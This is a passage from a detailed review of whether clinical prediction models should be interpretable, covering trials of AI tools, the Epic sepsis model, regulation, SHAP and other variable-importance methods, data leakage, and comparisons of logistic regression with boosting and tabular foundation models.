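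*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* calls the choice between testing and explanation a false dichotomy. It argues that every model should be thoroughly tested by default, and that people can then discuss separately whether a model also needs explanations. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats trials as a reason not to explain. But if Babic and colleagues are right that explanations can mislead, adding them to a well-tested model could make decisions worse, so the model and its explanations would need to be tested together.

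Babic and colleagues make an exception for rationing. If a hospital has too few dialysis machines and uses predicted kidney damage to decide who gets one, they would use a readable model from the start, even if it is somewhat less accurate, because patients are owed a fair procedure. *“Just” accuracy?* also argues that fairness in allocating medical resources demands explainability. This exception could be large, because a risk score that guides treatment when beds are available also helps to ration them when intensive care is full.

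### Where opaque models have a clear advantage

The case for opaque models is strongest for images, signals and free text. Babic and colleagues give the example of RhythmAnalytics, a deep network that detects more than 15 kinds of abnormal heart rhythm from electrocardiograms (ECGs). They think understanding how the network works matters less in such cases if it is more accurate than any readable model.

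A randomized trial in Taiwan, published in 2024, tested whether warnings from a deep network reduced deaths. The network used ECGs to estimate the risk of death for 15,965 hospital patients. Doctors received a warning about high-risk patients in one group but not in the other. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the warning group had died, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That is about seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, although the results are also statistically compatible with a very small benefit. The trial provides the kind of evidence London asks for, and the doctors did not need to know how the network estimated risk from an ECG.

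This position is harder to defend for tabular data. Babic and colleagues concede that complex models may not do much better than simple ones when the data are well structured and the variables are meaningful, as in predictions from a few items in a medical record.

*OASIS +* (EL-Manzalawy, Abbas and colleagues, 2021) argues that opaque models deserve a place there too. OASIS is a point score that doctors can add up by hand to predict whether a patient in intensive care will die in hospital. It uses ten facts from the first day, such as age, heart rate and urine output. OASIS+ uses the same ten facts but replaces the addition with 200 boosted trees. The team trained it on about 22,300 patients from one Boston hospital and tested it on 9,566 others from the same hospital, of whom 1,006 died.

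The AUC was 0.83 for OASIS+ and 0.77 for OASIS. At the cut-offs the team chose, OASIS+ would have flagged about 785 of the patients who died and OASIS about 705, and OASIS+ would have raised about 250 fewer false alarms. The gain seems to come mostly from the trees, which can represent curved relationships and interactions, rather than from training on the same hospital's patients. A logistic regression fitted to those patients had an AUC of only 0.77 with the original measurements and 0.78 with the OASIS points. The team did not try a GAM, so the comparison doesn't show that the model had to be opaque.

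EL-Manzalawy and colleagues say that models should meet the same standard as drugs. They propose randomized trials in which doctors see the model's predictions for some patients and not for others. If the patients whose doctors saw the predictions did better, hospitals should adopt the model whether or not anyone can interpret it. They point to beta blockers, which prolong life in some patients with heart failure although doctors understand the mechanism poorly. OASIS+ has not met this standard. Its evidence comes from past records at a single hospital, which the team acknowledges as a limitation.

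### How far the comparison with drugs holds

An aspirin tablet contains the same chemical in Boston and Copenhagen, but even an identical model may receive different inputs at each hospital. A laboratory can change its equipment, doctors can start recording a diagnosis differently, and a new treatment can weaken the link between a finding and death. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, differed in reliability between Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

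Drugs have this problem too, to a lesser extent. As London says, patients in ordinary clinics often differ from those in trials, and doctors have to guess how age or other illnesses will change a drug's effect. But the biology a drug acts on is much more stable than the record-keeping a model depends on. One or two good trials may be enough to support a drug's use for decades, whereas a model needs new checks whenever it moves to another hospital or the hospital using it changes.

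EL-Manzalawy and colleagues also want hospitals to build their own models and keep improving them with new data, variables and algorithms. These repeated changes are hard to reconcile with their standard for drugs. A chemist who altered a drug's molecule every year would need new trials, and few hospitals could run a randomized trial for each version of a local model. A regulator would have to decide how much a model can change before it needs a new trial.

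London reports that about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and that half of those that reach the last stage of trials fail there. Those drugs had looked promising in earlier tests. If models are like drugs, many that rank past patients well will not help future ones. The comparison with drugs therefore supports opaque models that have succeeded in trials much more than those with only a good AUC.

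Few models have been tested in randomized trials. Harvard AIM's *AI in randomized clinical trials* describes a review that found only 41 trials comparing AI tools with standard care, among more than 50,000 articles on AI and medicine published over a decade. None followed every item in the reporting guidelines for AI trials. The number has since grown, and researchers published 84 randomized trials of AI in clinical practice between January 2018 and August 2023. About four in five of these reported a favourable main result.

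That proportion is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about risk models that use tabular data. Many of the trials tested software that looks for polyps in colonoscopy video, and many measured how much doctors detected rather than whether patients lived longer or felt better. Trials with disappointing results are also less likely to be published in a journal. In *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, Ong, Johnson and Leeson searched for trials up to April 2026 and still describe the evidence on whether AI works in heart care as inconsistent.

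A trial also tests how the hospital responds to the model. In the Taiwanese trial, patients could benefit only if the network was right, the warning reached a doctor and the doctor did something useful. The same network might help no one in a hospital where doctors ignore warnings or have no free beds. The results of a drug trial also depend on what doctors and patients do, but usually less.

### The Epic sepsis model

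Epic, an American medical-records software company, supplied hundreds of hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model is the best-known case of one that hospitals adopted before outsiders had tested it properly. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients and published the results in 2021. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The AUC was 0.63, much closer to the 0.5 expected from guessing than the company's figures were. At the alert threshold, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts in 18% of stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

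This model was hard to understand mainly because Epic kept its weights secret. It was a form of logistic regression, so people could have read the weights if Epic had published them. Durán and Jongsma cite Jenna Burrell's distinction between opacity caused by corporate or state secrecy, by a reader's lack of technical knowledge, and by the nature of the algorithm. London's argument justifies only the last kind. It doesn't cover Epic's model, which the company could have explained at any time, whereas nobody could have explained aspirin's mechanism in 1920.

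The Michigan team found the problem without reading the formula, which supports the case for testing. But hospitals had already used the model on patients, and an open formula would have let outsiders look for faults much earlier. These points suggest that hospitals should ask for external testing before they switch a model on and should not accept secrecy in exchange for accuracy. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the Epic model as one of its cases to examine an "accountability vacuum", in which it is unclear who must validate, monitor and correct a clinical system.

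### What regulators ask for

Regulators generally require neither a readable model nor a randomized trial. Babic and colleagues reported in 2021 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared most AI devices through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, usually without a clinical trial. Many of the devices the FDA had allowed were opaque. Babic and colleagues argue that the agency should put less weight on explanations and more on well-designed trials, at least for some higher-risk devices.

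American law does reward transparency in one respect. Since 2016 it has exempted some decision software from regulation as a medical device. The software must advise health professionals, work from ordinary medical information and not analyse images or signals. Professionals must also be able to review the basis of its advice independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The FDA's guidance on this exemption, revised in January 2026, recommends a plain-language account of the software's logic, the data behind it and how well it has performed.

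CURB65 would easily meet the condition about independent review. A model with 200 boosted trees might not, and its developer would then have to go through the FDA as a device maker. The law therefore gives developers a reason to build readable models for tabular data without forbidding opaque ones. This incentive doesn't extend to networks that analyze X-rays or ECGs, because the exemption excludes them however transparent they are.

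The European Union's AI Act classes many medical AI systems as high-risk. Their makers must design them so that users can interpret the output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. These duties were originally due to begin in August 2027 for AI in medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028. The duties do not ban opaque models, because a hospital can know what a network is for, how accurate it is and when it tends to fail without being able to follow its calculations.

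## The case for opaque models reported with variable-importance rankings

Many clinical researchers try to balance accuracy and interpretability by training a boosted model or a deep network, then publishing a ranking of its predictors so that doctors can see what the model relies on. *Explainable AI for Predicting Mortality Risk in Metastatic Cancer*, a January 2026 study, is a typical example. It compared five kinds of model, chose a boosted one, ranked its predictors by SHAP value and used the top ones in a conventional survival analysis.

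Ikemura, Bellin and colleagues (2021), in *Using Automated Machine Learning to Predict the Mortality of Patients With COVID-19*, give the usual reason for reporting variable-importance rankings with an opaque model. Doctors need to use their intuition to judge whether the model is correct, so they must be able to compare its behaviour with what is biologically plausible. Babic and colleagues objected to post-hoc explanations of single predictions. A ranking is also a post-hoc explanation, but it usually summarizes a model over many patients, so their objection largely does not apply.

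### How researchers calculate a ranking

The oldest method, split gain, works only for models made of trees. Each time a tree splits a group of patients, for example by urea level, the two new groups should be less mixed than the old one. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Identification of Time-Series Pattern Marker in Its Application to Mortality Analysis*, give the standard formulas. The Gini impurity *G* measures how mixed a group is, and the gain *I* is the fall in impurity that a split produces:

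$$G = 1 - \sum_c p_c^2 \qquad\qquad I = wG - w_LG_L - w_RG_R$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of the group with outcome *c*, *w* is the number of patients in the group, and *L* and *R* mark the two new groups. Suppose 100 patients reach a split and 20 of them died, so *G* is 0.32. The split puts 60 patients on the left, of whom 3 died, and 40 on the right, of whom 17 died. The new impurities are 0.095 and 0.489, and the gain is 32 − 5.7 − 19.55, or 6.75. A predictor's importance in one tree is the total gain from the splits that use it, as a share of the total gain from all splits. The software averages these shares over the trees. Gradient boosting programs usually replace Gini impurity with the error left by the earlier trees.

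Permutation importance works for any model, even a secret one, because it needs only the predictions:

$$P_j = s(Y, f(X)) - s(Y, f(X_j))$$

In this formula, *f* is the model, *Y* the outcomes, *X* the patients' data and *s* a measure of performance such as the AUC. $X_j$ is the same data with predictor *j*'s values shuffled among the patients. If shuffling urea lowers the AUC from 0.83 to 0.78, urea has an importance of 0.05. The researcher does not retrain the model, so the result shows how much this model depends on urea, and another model might do just as well without it.

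SHAP starts with single patients. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit among players according to what each contributes. In SHAP the players are the predictors, and the profit is the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction. Predictor *i* receives

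$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

*F* is the set of all predictors, and *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's expected prediction given only the patient's values for the predictors in *S*, so the bracket is the change in that prediction from adding *i* to *S*. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the predictors in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*, so the formula averages *i*'s contribution over every ordering.

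Suppose that predictor A alone raises the log-odds of death by 1, B alone also raises them by 1, and the two together raise them by 3. For a patient who has both, and with a patient who has neither as the starting point, there are two orders to average:

| Order | A's contribution | B's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 1 | 2 |
| B first, then A | 2 | 1 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 1.5 | 1.5 |

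The two values add up to 3, as they should. This total includes an interaction worth 1, which appears only in patients who have both predictors. The calculation splits the interaction equally between A and B, giving each a value of 1.5. They would receive the same values in a model where each always added 1.5, so a reader cannot tell from the values that there is an interaction. Someone who took 1.5 as the effect of A would overestimate the risk of a patient with A alone, whose log-odds rise by only 1.

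*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) introduced separate interaction values that solve this problem. In the example, these values would be 1 for A, 1 for B and 1 for the pair. Authors who print only the usual ranking omit the interaction values.

Lundberg and Lee proved that no other way of adding up contributions has all three properties they consider desirable. Two of these are that the values sum exactly to the prediction, and that a predictor's value never falls when the model changes to give that predictor a larger effect, whatever the other predictors are. Exact calculation can take a great deal of computation, because it considers every group of predictors. The 46 findings in the pneumonia records form about 70 trillion groups, so programs for most kinds of model estimate SHAP values from a sample. They also often treat predictors as independent of each other, which can give misleading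 values when predictors are correlated. *Explainable AI for Trees* added a fast exact method for tree models, which is probably one reason SHAP is so often used with gradient boosting.

To turn SHAP values into a ranking, researchers average their absolute size over all *n* patients:

$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl|\phi_j^{(k)}\bigr|$$

Authors ignore the signs of a predictor's contributions when averaging them across patients, because a predictor that raised risk for half the patients and lowered it for the rest could otherwise average zero. The ranking therefore doesn't show whether a predictor raises or lowers risk, so many authors add a plot with a dot for each patient, coloured by the patient's value for that predictor.

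Some researchers also apply SHAP to models that people can already read. *Risk factors for prolonged respiratory support in late preterm infants*, from June 2026, applies it to a Cox model, a standard regression for the time until an event. Like logistic regression, a Cox model gives each predictor a weight. In a linear model with independent predictors, a predictor's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average, so the ranking adds little information beyond the weights.

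### Partial dependence plots

A ranking doesn't show whether risk rises steadily with a predictor or jumps at some level. Researchers therefore often add a partial dependence plot, which shows the average prediction at each value *v* of a predictor:

$$PD_j(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f\bigl(v,\, x_{-j}^{(k)}\bigr)$$

Here $x_{-j}^{(k)}$ means patient *k*'s values for all the other predictors. To plot age, a researcher sets every patient's age to 40, leaves the other values unchanged and averages the predictions, then does the same for 41, 42 and so on. In Ikemura and colleagues' plots, predicted deaths from COVID-19 rose with age from about 50, and with blood glucose only up to about 300 mg per decilitre.

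Such a curve looks like a shape function in a GAM, but a GAM calculates its predictions from its curves, while a partial dependence plot only averages an opaque model's predictions. In the example above, suppose that half the patients have B, whether or not they have A. On the log-odds scale, the plot would show A adding the average effect, 1.5, although A actually adds 1 for patients without B and 2 for patients with it.

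### Finding faults and comparing models

The best argument for rankings is that they can reveal serious mistakes that go unnoticed when the AUC is good, such as data leakage, where a predictor contains information about the outcome that the model should not have. *Prediction of Incident Hypertension Within the Next Year* describes a boosted model that used health records from Maine to predict who would be newly diagnosed with high blood pressure. Its AUC was 0.917 in 823,627 people from 2013 and 0.870 in 680,810 people from the following year. The abstract mentions sensible predictors such as type 2 diabetes and lipid disorders.

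The full ranking was in an appendix. Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, noticed that five of the six most important predictors were common drugs for high blood pressure. The model may therefore have been finding people who already had high blood pressure but no recorded diagnosis. A doctor could have identified them from their prescriptions. Testing the model on a later year did not expose the problem, because the later records could have the same gap.

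Leakage can account for much of a model's apparent accuracy. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues built a model to predict which COVID-19 patients would enter intensive care, and included mechanical ventilation as a predictor, although it usually begins only after a patient has been admitted there. When they removed it, the AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and the share of positive predictions that were correct fell from 49% to 17%.

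Someone still has to recognize leakage in a variable-importance ranking. The hypertension team published their own ranking and apparently saw nothing wrong with it. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues stress that no statistical method can identify leakage, so a person has to know how each predictor relates to the outcome over time. Readable models have the same limitation, as the 1990s pneumonia project showed. But a ranking at least gives outsiders something to check, and in this case it exposed the leakage even though the model had thousands of possible inputs.

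Rankings also help researchers compare models. Ikemura and colleagues trained many models on 4,313 patients admitted to a New York hospital system with COVID-19, of whom 1,087 died within 30 days, and charted the importance of each predictor in each model. Many of the models relied on age, blood oxygen and blood pressure, consistent with other clinical findings. This agreement suggests that the importance of these predictors is not a quirk of one algorithm, but it is not independent confirmation, because all the models learned from the same patients. If the records had contained a pattern like the one for asthma, every model could have learned it.

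Hospitals can also use these methods to monitor a model after they start using it. *Explainable AI for Trees* describes finding which predictors are making a hospital model's performance worse over time. If a laboratory changes its equipment, for example, engineers could use this to trace the problem to the affected test, whereas a falling AUC would only show that something was wrong.

### Using an opaque model to design a simpler one

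A ranking can also help researchers shorten a model. Ikemura and colleagues cut 48 predictors to ten, using clinical judgement as well as SHAP values. They wanted to represent each major biological process, and when two predictors measured the same thing, they preferred the one with fewer missing values. The best model's AUC fell only from 0.917 to 0.903. Doctors would have far fewer values to enter, but the ten-predictor model was still a combination of several opaque models.

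*Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men*, an August 2026 study of 13,519 men, found that a model with six predictors discriminated almost as well as one with 25. Boosted trees had no real advantage over logistic regression in this dataset, so a hospital could use a regression with few predictors instead of an opaque model.

Yan (2026) used SHAP to improve a readable model, a Cox model. The November 2026 study covered 220,341 patients aged 50 or over in Lothian, Scotland, of whom 8,489 had a fall or related injury within a year. An opaque model, a random survival forest, learned to predict these events. A program then turned the forest's SHAP values into recommendations for the Cox model about which predictors to drop, which ones needed a curve instead of a straight line, and which pairs interacted.

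From 59 candidate predictors, the program dropped 15. It recommended curves for age, frailty, body mass index and the deprivation of the patient's area, and interactions between age and four other predictors, including stroke and osteoporosis. The study also repeated the procedure with all 409 available predictors:

| Candidate predictors | Cox model | C-index | Parameters | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
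| 59 | Original | 0.715 | 73 | 0.961 |
| 59 | SHAP-guided | 0.719 | 70 | 0.962 |
| 409 | Original | 0.713 | 423 | 0.846 |
| 409 | SHAP-guided | 0.722 | 129 | 0.952 |

A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme. With 59 candidates, the gain in C-index was only 0.004 (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.007). The result with 409 candidates is more impressive, because the guided model was less than a third the size of the original and better calibrated. The original was clearly overfitted, though, so other sensible ways of dropping predictors might also have helped. All the test patients came from the same region and period as the training patients.

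SHAP is probably safest when it is used to help build a Cox model for doctors, because people can read and test that model without relying on the SHAP values. Misleading SHAP values might make the model less accurate or add unnecessary terms, but its weights would still show how it makes each prediction.

*Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues, 2026) uses more of the opaque model than a list of its predictors. A nomogram is a chart on which a doctor finds the points for each of a patient's values and adds them up to get a risk. Researchers often make one by ranking a boosted model's predictors with SHAP and fitting a new logistic regression to the top ones. This discards the curves and interactions that the boosted model learned, which may have made it more accurate.

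In the September 2026 study, the team calculated the average effect of every predictor and every pair of predictors in each opaque model, much as in a partial dependence plot. They then fitted a second regression to the patients' actual outcomes to select which of these effects to keep and how much weight to give each. The resulting nomogram makes its own predictions, so a hospital could use it in place of the opaque model.

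The team tested this on 50,356 adults who received heart transplants in the United States, using transplants up to 2019 to build the models and those from 2020 to 2022 to test them. They converted a neural network, a random forest, a boosted model, a logistic regression and a published risk score into nomograms. The source models had modest AUCs for death within a year, between 0.619 and 0.646, and the nomograms' AUCs differed from these by −0.003 to +0.011. All five nomograms met the team's standard of keeping at least 90% of the source model's AUC above 0.5. For a source model with an AUC of 0.64, that means an AUC of at least 0.626.

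The nomograms from the three machine-learning models had 22 to 30 terms, including seven to ten interactions, which is a lot for a doctor to work through. Pigot and colleagues also made versions with five to eleven terms, but only two of the five versions met the standard, even after their curves were refitted. A GAM fitted directly to the same data had an AUC of 0.645 and an explainable boosting machine had 0.647, so they acknowledge that the task did not require an opaque model. Their method seems most useful to a hospital that already relies on an opaque model and wants to replace it while keeping what the model has learned.

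### How authors describe their findings

A ranking supports a claim about a model, such as "this model relies heavily on blood pressure". Authors often use rankings to make claims about patients as well. In their abstract, Ikemura and colleagues first refer to "variables that drove model predictions" and later to variables that "correlated with mortality". In the discussion, they suggest that the weak association between low albumin and death may offer insight into how COVID-19 causes disease, and that hospitals should prioritize tests for the ten chosen predictors.

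Their retraining experiment shows that ten predictors are nearly enough to predict death in these patients, but not that ordering those tests first would improve treatment. The team is more careful about blood pressure, the most important predictor in their best single models. They note that it may only identify severely ill patients whose blood pressure has already fallen and who are about to die.

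*Explainable AI–based prognostication of patients with resectable colorectal liver metastases* (September 2026) similarly says that SHAP identifies the predictors that contribute most to individual predictions and "thereby" helps to identify clinically meaningful ones. But a predictor can contribute a lot to a prediction without being something a doctor could usefully change.

Habbous, Austin and colleagues (2026), in *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score*, word their main finding more precisely, calling age the "most influential model-building feature", which is plainly a statement about the model. They predicted death within a year for 12.1 million adults in Ontario, mainly so that researchers could adjust other studies for how ill people were. Their best model, built with the boosting program CatBoost, had an AUC of 0.933, compared with 0.931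 for an explainable boosting machine and 0.926 for logistic regression.

They also report average marginal effects. To calculate the effect of palliative care, they predicted everybody's risk as if nobody had received it, predicted it again as if everybody had, and averaged the differences. Palliative care had the largest effect, at 4.03 percentage points, followed by serious liver disease at 2.60 and metastatic cancer at 1.53. Age probably ranks first in importance because it varies across the whole population, while very few people receive palliative care. A reader who saw only the ranking could miss how much palliative care changes the prediction for those few.

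Habbous and colleagues define a marginal effect as the change in the outcome "due to" an increase in the predictor, but the calculation shows only how the model's prediction changes. The model gave higher risks of death to patients receiving palliative care, but doctors offer this care to people who are already likely to die, so the result does not mean that the care kills them. The model also gave slightly lower risks to people with AIDS, and the team suggests that such results probably come from other differences between patients.

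### What the reporting guideline requires

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), the main guideline for papers on clinical prediction models, lists 27 items that authors should report, whether they used regression or machine learning. No item requires variable importance or any other post-hoc explanation, although authors may add one because the list is a minimum. Under the guideline, authors should explain how they chose the predictors, define each one, and say when and how they measured it. They should also report the model's performance with confidence intervals, including for important groups of patients.

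The accompanying *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024) says researchers should measure predictors no later than when doctors would use the model. That would rule out ventilation as a predictor of admission to intensive care. The checklist also says authors may need to confirm that no predictor is a proxy for the outcome. A variable-importance ranking is a quick way to look for such proxies.

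The guideline asks for the full model, as a formula, code or a program, in enough detail for others to make predictions for new patients. A ranking cannot meet this requirement, because nobody can calculate a patient's risk from it. Habbous and colleagues published their CatBoost models as files, so anyone with suitable data can shuffle the predictors, calculate SHAP values or draw partial dependence plots, and investigate a suspicious pattern the original team did not consider.

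## How much discrimination complex models add

In the studies described so far, the gain in AUC over logistic regression ranges from 0.007, for a boosted model of 12.1 million adults in Ontario, to 0.09, for a neural network in the 1990s pneumonia project. A single study can therefore support a claim of either a large gain or a negligible one. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) pooled the results of many studies. The review is old, but most later work on the question starts from it.

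### The 2019 review

The team searched for papers published between January 2016 and August 2017 that predicted a yes-or-no clinical outcome with both logistic regression and machine learning. They left out models of single images or signals. Of 927 papers, 71 qualified, with a median of 1,250 patients and 19 candidate predictors. The most common machine-learning methods were single decision trees, random forests, neural networks and support vector machines, which fit a boundary between patients with the outcome and those without it.

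The papers contained 282 usable comparisons between a logistic regression and a machine-learning model. The team checked each one for five design faults and rated it at low risk of bias only if it clearly had none of them. They then compared AUCs on the logit scale:

$$\text{logit(AUC)} = \log\frac{\text{AUC}}{1-\text{AUC}}$$

This scale stretches differences near 1, where little room is left to improve. The last column of the table converts the results back to the AUC scale, assuming logistic regression has an AUC of 0.75.

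| Comparisons | Number | Machine learning's advantage in logit(AUC) | 95% interval | AUC of machine learning, if regression has 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 282 | 0.25 | 0.12 to 0.38 | 0.79 (0.77 to 0.81) |
| Low risk of bias | 145 | 0.00 | −0.18 to 0.18 | 0.75 (0.71 to 0.78) |
| High risk of bias | 137 | 0.34 | 0.20 to 0.47 | 0.81 (0.79 to 0.83) |

Machine learning had a clear advantage only in the comparisons at high risk of bias. But the review's title is stronger than its evidence. The interval for the low-risk comparisons includes an average gain of about 0.03, which is more than many of the gains people argue about, and a slightly larger average loss. A large average advantage is therefore unlikely, but a small one is still possible. An average of zero could also hide real gains on some datasets and real losses on others.

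The average also mixes very different methods. Single decision trees, which people can often read, did worse than logistic regression in the low-risk comparisons, by 0.34 on the logit scale, which would lower an AUC of 0.75 to 0.68. Random forests did slightly better than regression (0.06) and neural networks slightly worse (−0.12), but both results are compatible with no difference. Only 16 of the 71 studies used boosted trees, and only three clearly used a neural network with more than one hidden layer. The review therefore provides little evidence about the opaque models that a hospital would consider today.

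### How a study can exaggerate the gain

The most common fault was in how researchers tested their models. Christodoulou and colleagues found that in 48 of the 71 studies, the validation of at least one model was biased or too poorly described to judge. Often the researchers had chosen a model's settings or predictors using data from all the patients, including those they later used to test it.

This matters more for a flexible model because it has more settings to choose. Suppose a study has 1,250 patients and an outcome rate of 18%, the medians in the review, and holds back 30% of the patients for testing. If a model's true AUC is 0.75, its measured AUC on those 375 patients has a standard error of nearly 0.04. A researcher who tries 50 versions of a boosted model on them and reports the best will probably report an AUC that is too high by chance. An ordinary logistic regression with fixed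 predictors has only one version, so this selection can't inflate its AUC.

The other four faults are differences in how researchers treated the two models:

- They selected predictors from the data for one model but not for the other.
- They handled continuous measurements differently, for example by giving the regression only "under 65" and "65 or over" while the random forest received exact ages.
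- They gave the models different predictors.
- They corrected for a rare outcome in only one of them.

Any of these sources of bias could favour either side, but researchers who want to show that a new method works have little reason to look for the ones that favour it. The difference between comparisons at high and low risk of bias was largest for neural networks. Their advantage in logit AUC was 0.71 in the high-risk comparisons, enough to raise an AUC from 0.75 to 0.86, but they had no advantage in the low-risk ones.

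Some of the gains in the high-risk comparisons may be real, however, so the figure of 0.34 does not measure how much the faults inflate AUCs. The high-risk and low-risk comparisons came largely from different studies with different patients, and the team counted a comparison as high-risk even if the paper was merely unclear.

### Recent comparisons on hospital data

Three studies from 2026 compare logistic regression with boosting, which the review hardly covered. The largest, *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (Adisa, 2026), used 415,231 admissions to a Boston hospital, from the public MIMIC-IV database, to predict which patients would return within 30 days. Adisa trained the models on the earliest 70% of admissions and tested them on the latest 15%. XGBoost, a boosting program, had an AUC of 0.696 (95% interval 0.691 to 0.701),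 compared with 0.675 (0.669 to 0.680) for logistic regression.

With 62,285 admissions in the test set, this gain of 0.021 is very unlikely to be due to chance. But both models rank patients poorly. They used 26 predictors, such as age, diagnoses and previous admissions, but no laboratory results. Adisa cites a review of 26 earlier readmission models, most of which had AUCs of about 0.65 to 0.70. The choice of algorithm seems to matter less here than the lack of information about why people return to hospital.

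In *A Domain-Structured Ensemble Framework for Perioperative Outcome Prediction*, Shukla and Barboi (2026) predicted delirium (sudden confusion) after surgery in Indiana. They used records of 2,693 operations followed by delirium and 2,693 that were not, matched on the patient's age, sex and race and the year of surgery. With 74 predictors, a boosted model had an AUC of 0.849, and two forms of logistic regression had AUCs of 0.813 and 0.809. A random forest, which is as opaque as the boosted model, was hardly better than regression, with an AUC of 0.821.

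The results also varied between boosted models. Carefully tuned XGBoost had an AUC of 0.827 to 0.839, lower than the untuned boosted model's. A third boosting program had an AUC of 0.879 with only the 12 predictors that described the operation. This is odd, because the models with 74 predictors also had those 12 available. Combining separate models for the patient, the operation and the anaesthetic raised the AUC to 0.899, but the team didn't report a logistic regression built in the same way. The gain from boosting could therefore be from 0.014 to 0.036, depending on which boosting program is used. Because of the matching, none of these AUCs would apply to ordinary surgical patients.

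In *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction*, Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on eight much smaller datasets from one Chinese hospital, with 289 to 1,741 patients each. They divided each dataset into five parts, trained the models on four and tested them on the fifth, and repeated the procedure ten times. The table compares logistic regression with the best-performing boosted model in each study and with TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, on four of the eight tasks.

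| Study and outcome | Records | Logistic regression | Boosting | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adisa: readmission | 415,231 | 0.675 | 0.696 | |
| Shukla and Barboi: delirium, all predictors | 5,386 | 0.813 | 0.849 | |
| Wu and colleagues: unexplained stroke, from laboratory tests | 289 | 0.831 | 0.883 | 0.887 |
| Wu and colleagues: unexplained stroke, from heart ultrasound | 310 | 0.785 | 0.786 | 0.784 |
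| Wu and colleagues: adenomyosis, a disease of the womb | 1,192 | 0.887 | 0.887 | 0.901 |
| Wu and colleagues: blood clots in intensive care | 789 | 0.693 | 0.775 | 0.777 |

Two of these gains are large, and both come from datasets with fewer than 800 patients. The paper's narrow intervals understate the uncertainty, because repeating a test ten times on the same 289 people does not add new people. However, CatBoost (the boosted model in these rows) and TabPFN have very similar results on all four tasks, so the large gains are less likely to be quirks of one algorithm. TabPFN added at most 0.014 in the ultrasound and adenomyosis data, where logistic regression did as well as CatBoost.

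An opaque model can also do far worse than a simple one. TabNet, a deep network designed for tabular data, had an AUC of 0.350 on the first stroke dataset, so it ranked patients worse than chance. Wu and colleagues ran most of the deep networks with default or recommended settings because tuning them took about 24 hours for two small datasets. Better tuning might have helped, but many hospital researchers would probably use the default settings too.

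### Tabular foundation models

Small datasets used to give complex models too few patients to learn from, but TabPFN needs less of a hospital's own data because it is pretrained. In 2025, *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* reported that TabPFN beat all earlier methods by a wide margin on datasets with up to 10,000 rows. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of tables from many fields, also found foundation models ahead on small datasets.

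The advantage is less consistent on clinical data. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared version 2.5 of TabPFN with 12 established models on 12 tasks, mostly about cancer. The datasets had between 788 and 139,528 patients and between 15 and 1,877 variables. TabPFN had a higher AUC than the best established model for each task in two cases and a lower AUC in ten, but most differences were no larger than 0.02.

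This is a harsh test for TabPFN, because the best of 12 results on the same test patients usually includes some luck. The paper's intervals also understate the uncertainty, since the team resampled the training patients but always used the same test patients. "About equal" is therefore a fairer summary than two wins and ten losses. Of the 21 earlier clinical papers the team reviewed, seven favoured TabPFN, seven favoured established machine learning and seven gave mixed results.

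Among the established models, a boosted model performed best on 11 of the 12 tasks and a random forest on the other; logistic regression was never the best. The study therefore mainly compares opaque models with each other. A hospital that already uses boosting would gain little accuracy by switching to TabPFN, and it would wait longer for results. Even on a powerful graphics processor, TabPFN's median running time was 5.5 times that of the best established model.

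Foundation models have performed less well on large hospital databases. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), an older version of TabPFN scored 0.773 on MIMIC data, and XGBoost scored 0.819. On eICU, a database of intensive-care patients, the scores were 0.741 and 0.792. TabPFN scored higher than XGBoost on small datasets for diabetes (0.844 against 0.828) and heart disease (0.900 against 0.885).

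*Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) examined this pattern by training models on 1,000 to 50,000 patients from the same two databases. Foundation models did best with about 1,000 patients. Beyond about 10,000, deep networks trained for the task matched or overtook several of them. Some foundation models also got worse as the number of predictors rose towards 500, because the useful predictors were mixed with many that carried little information.

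Many foundation models can't take in a whole hospital database at once, so a program gives them the past patients who most resemble the new one. The paper proposes training this program to judge resemblance by the variables that matter for the outcome, so that patients no longer count as similar just because they share dozens of irrelevant values. With this change, a foundation model called TabDPT had the best average rank on the large databases.

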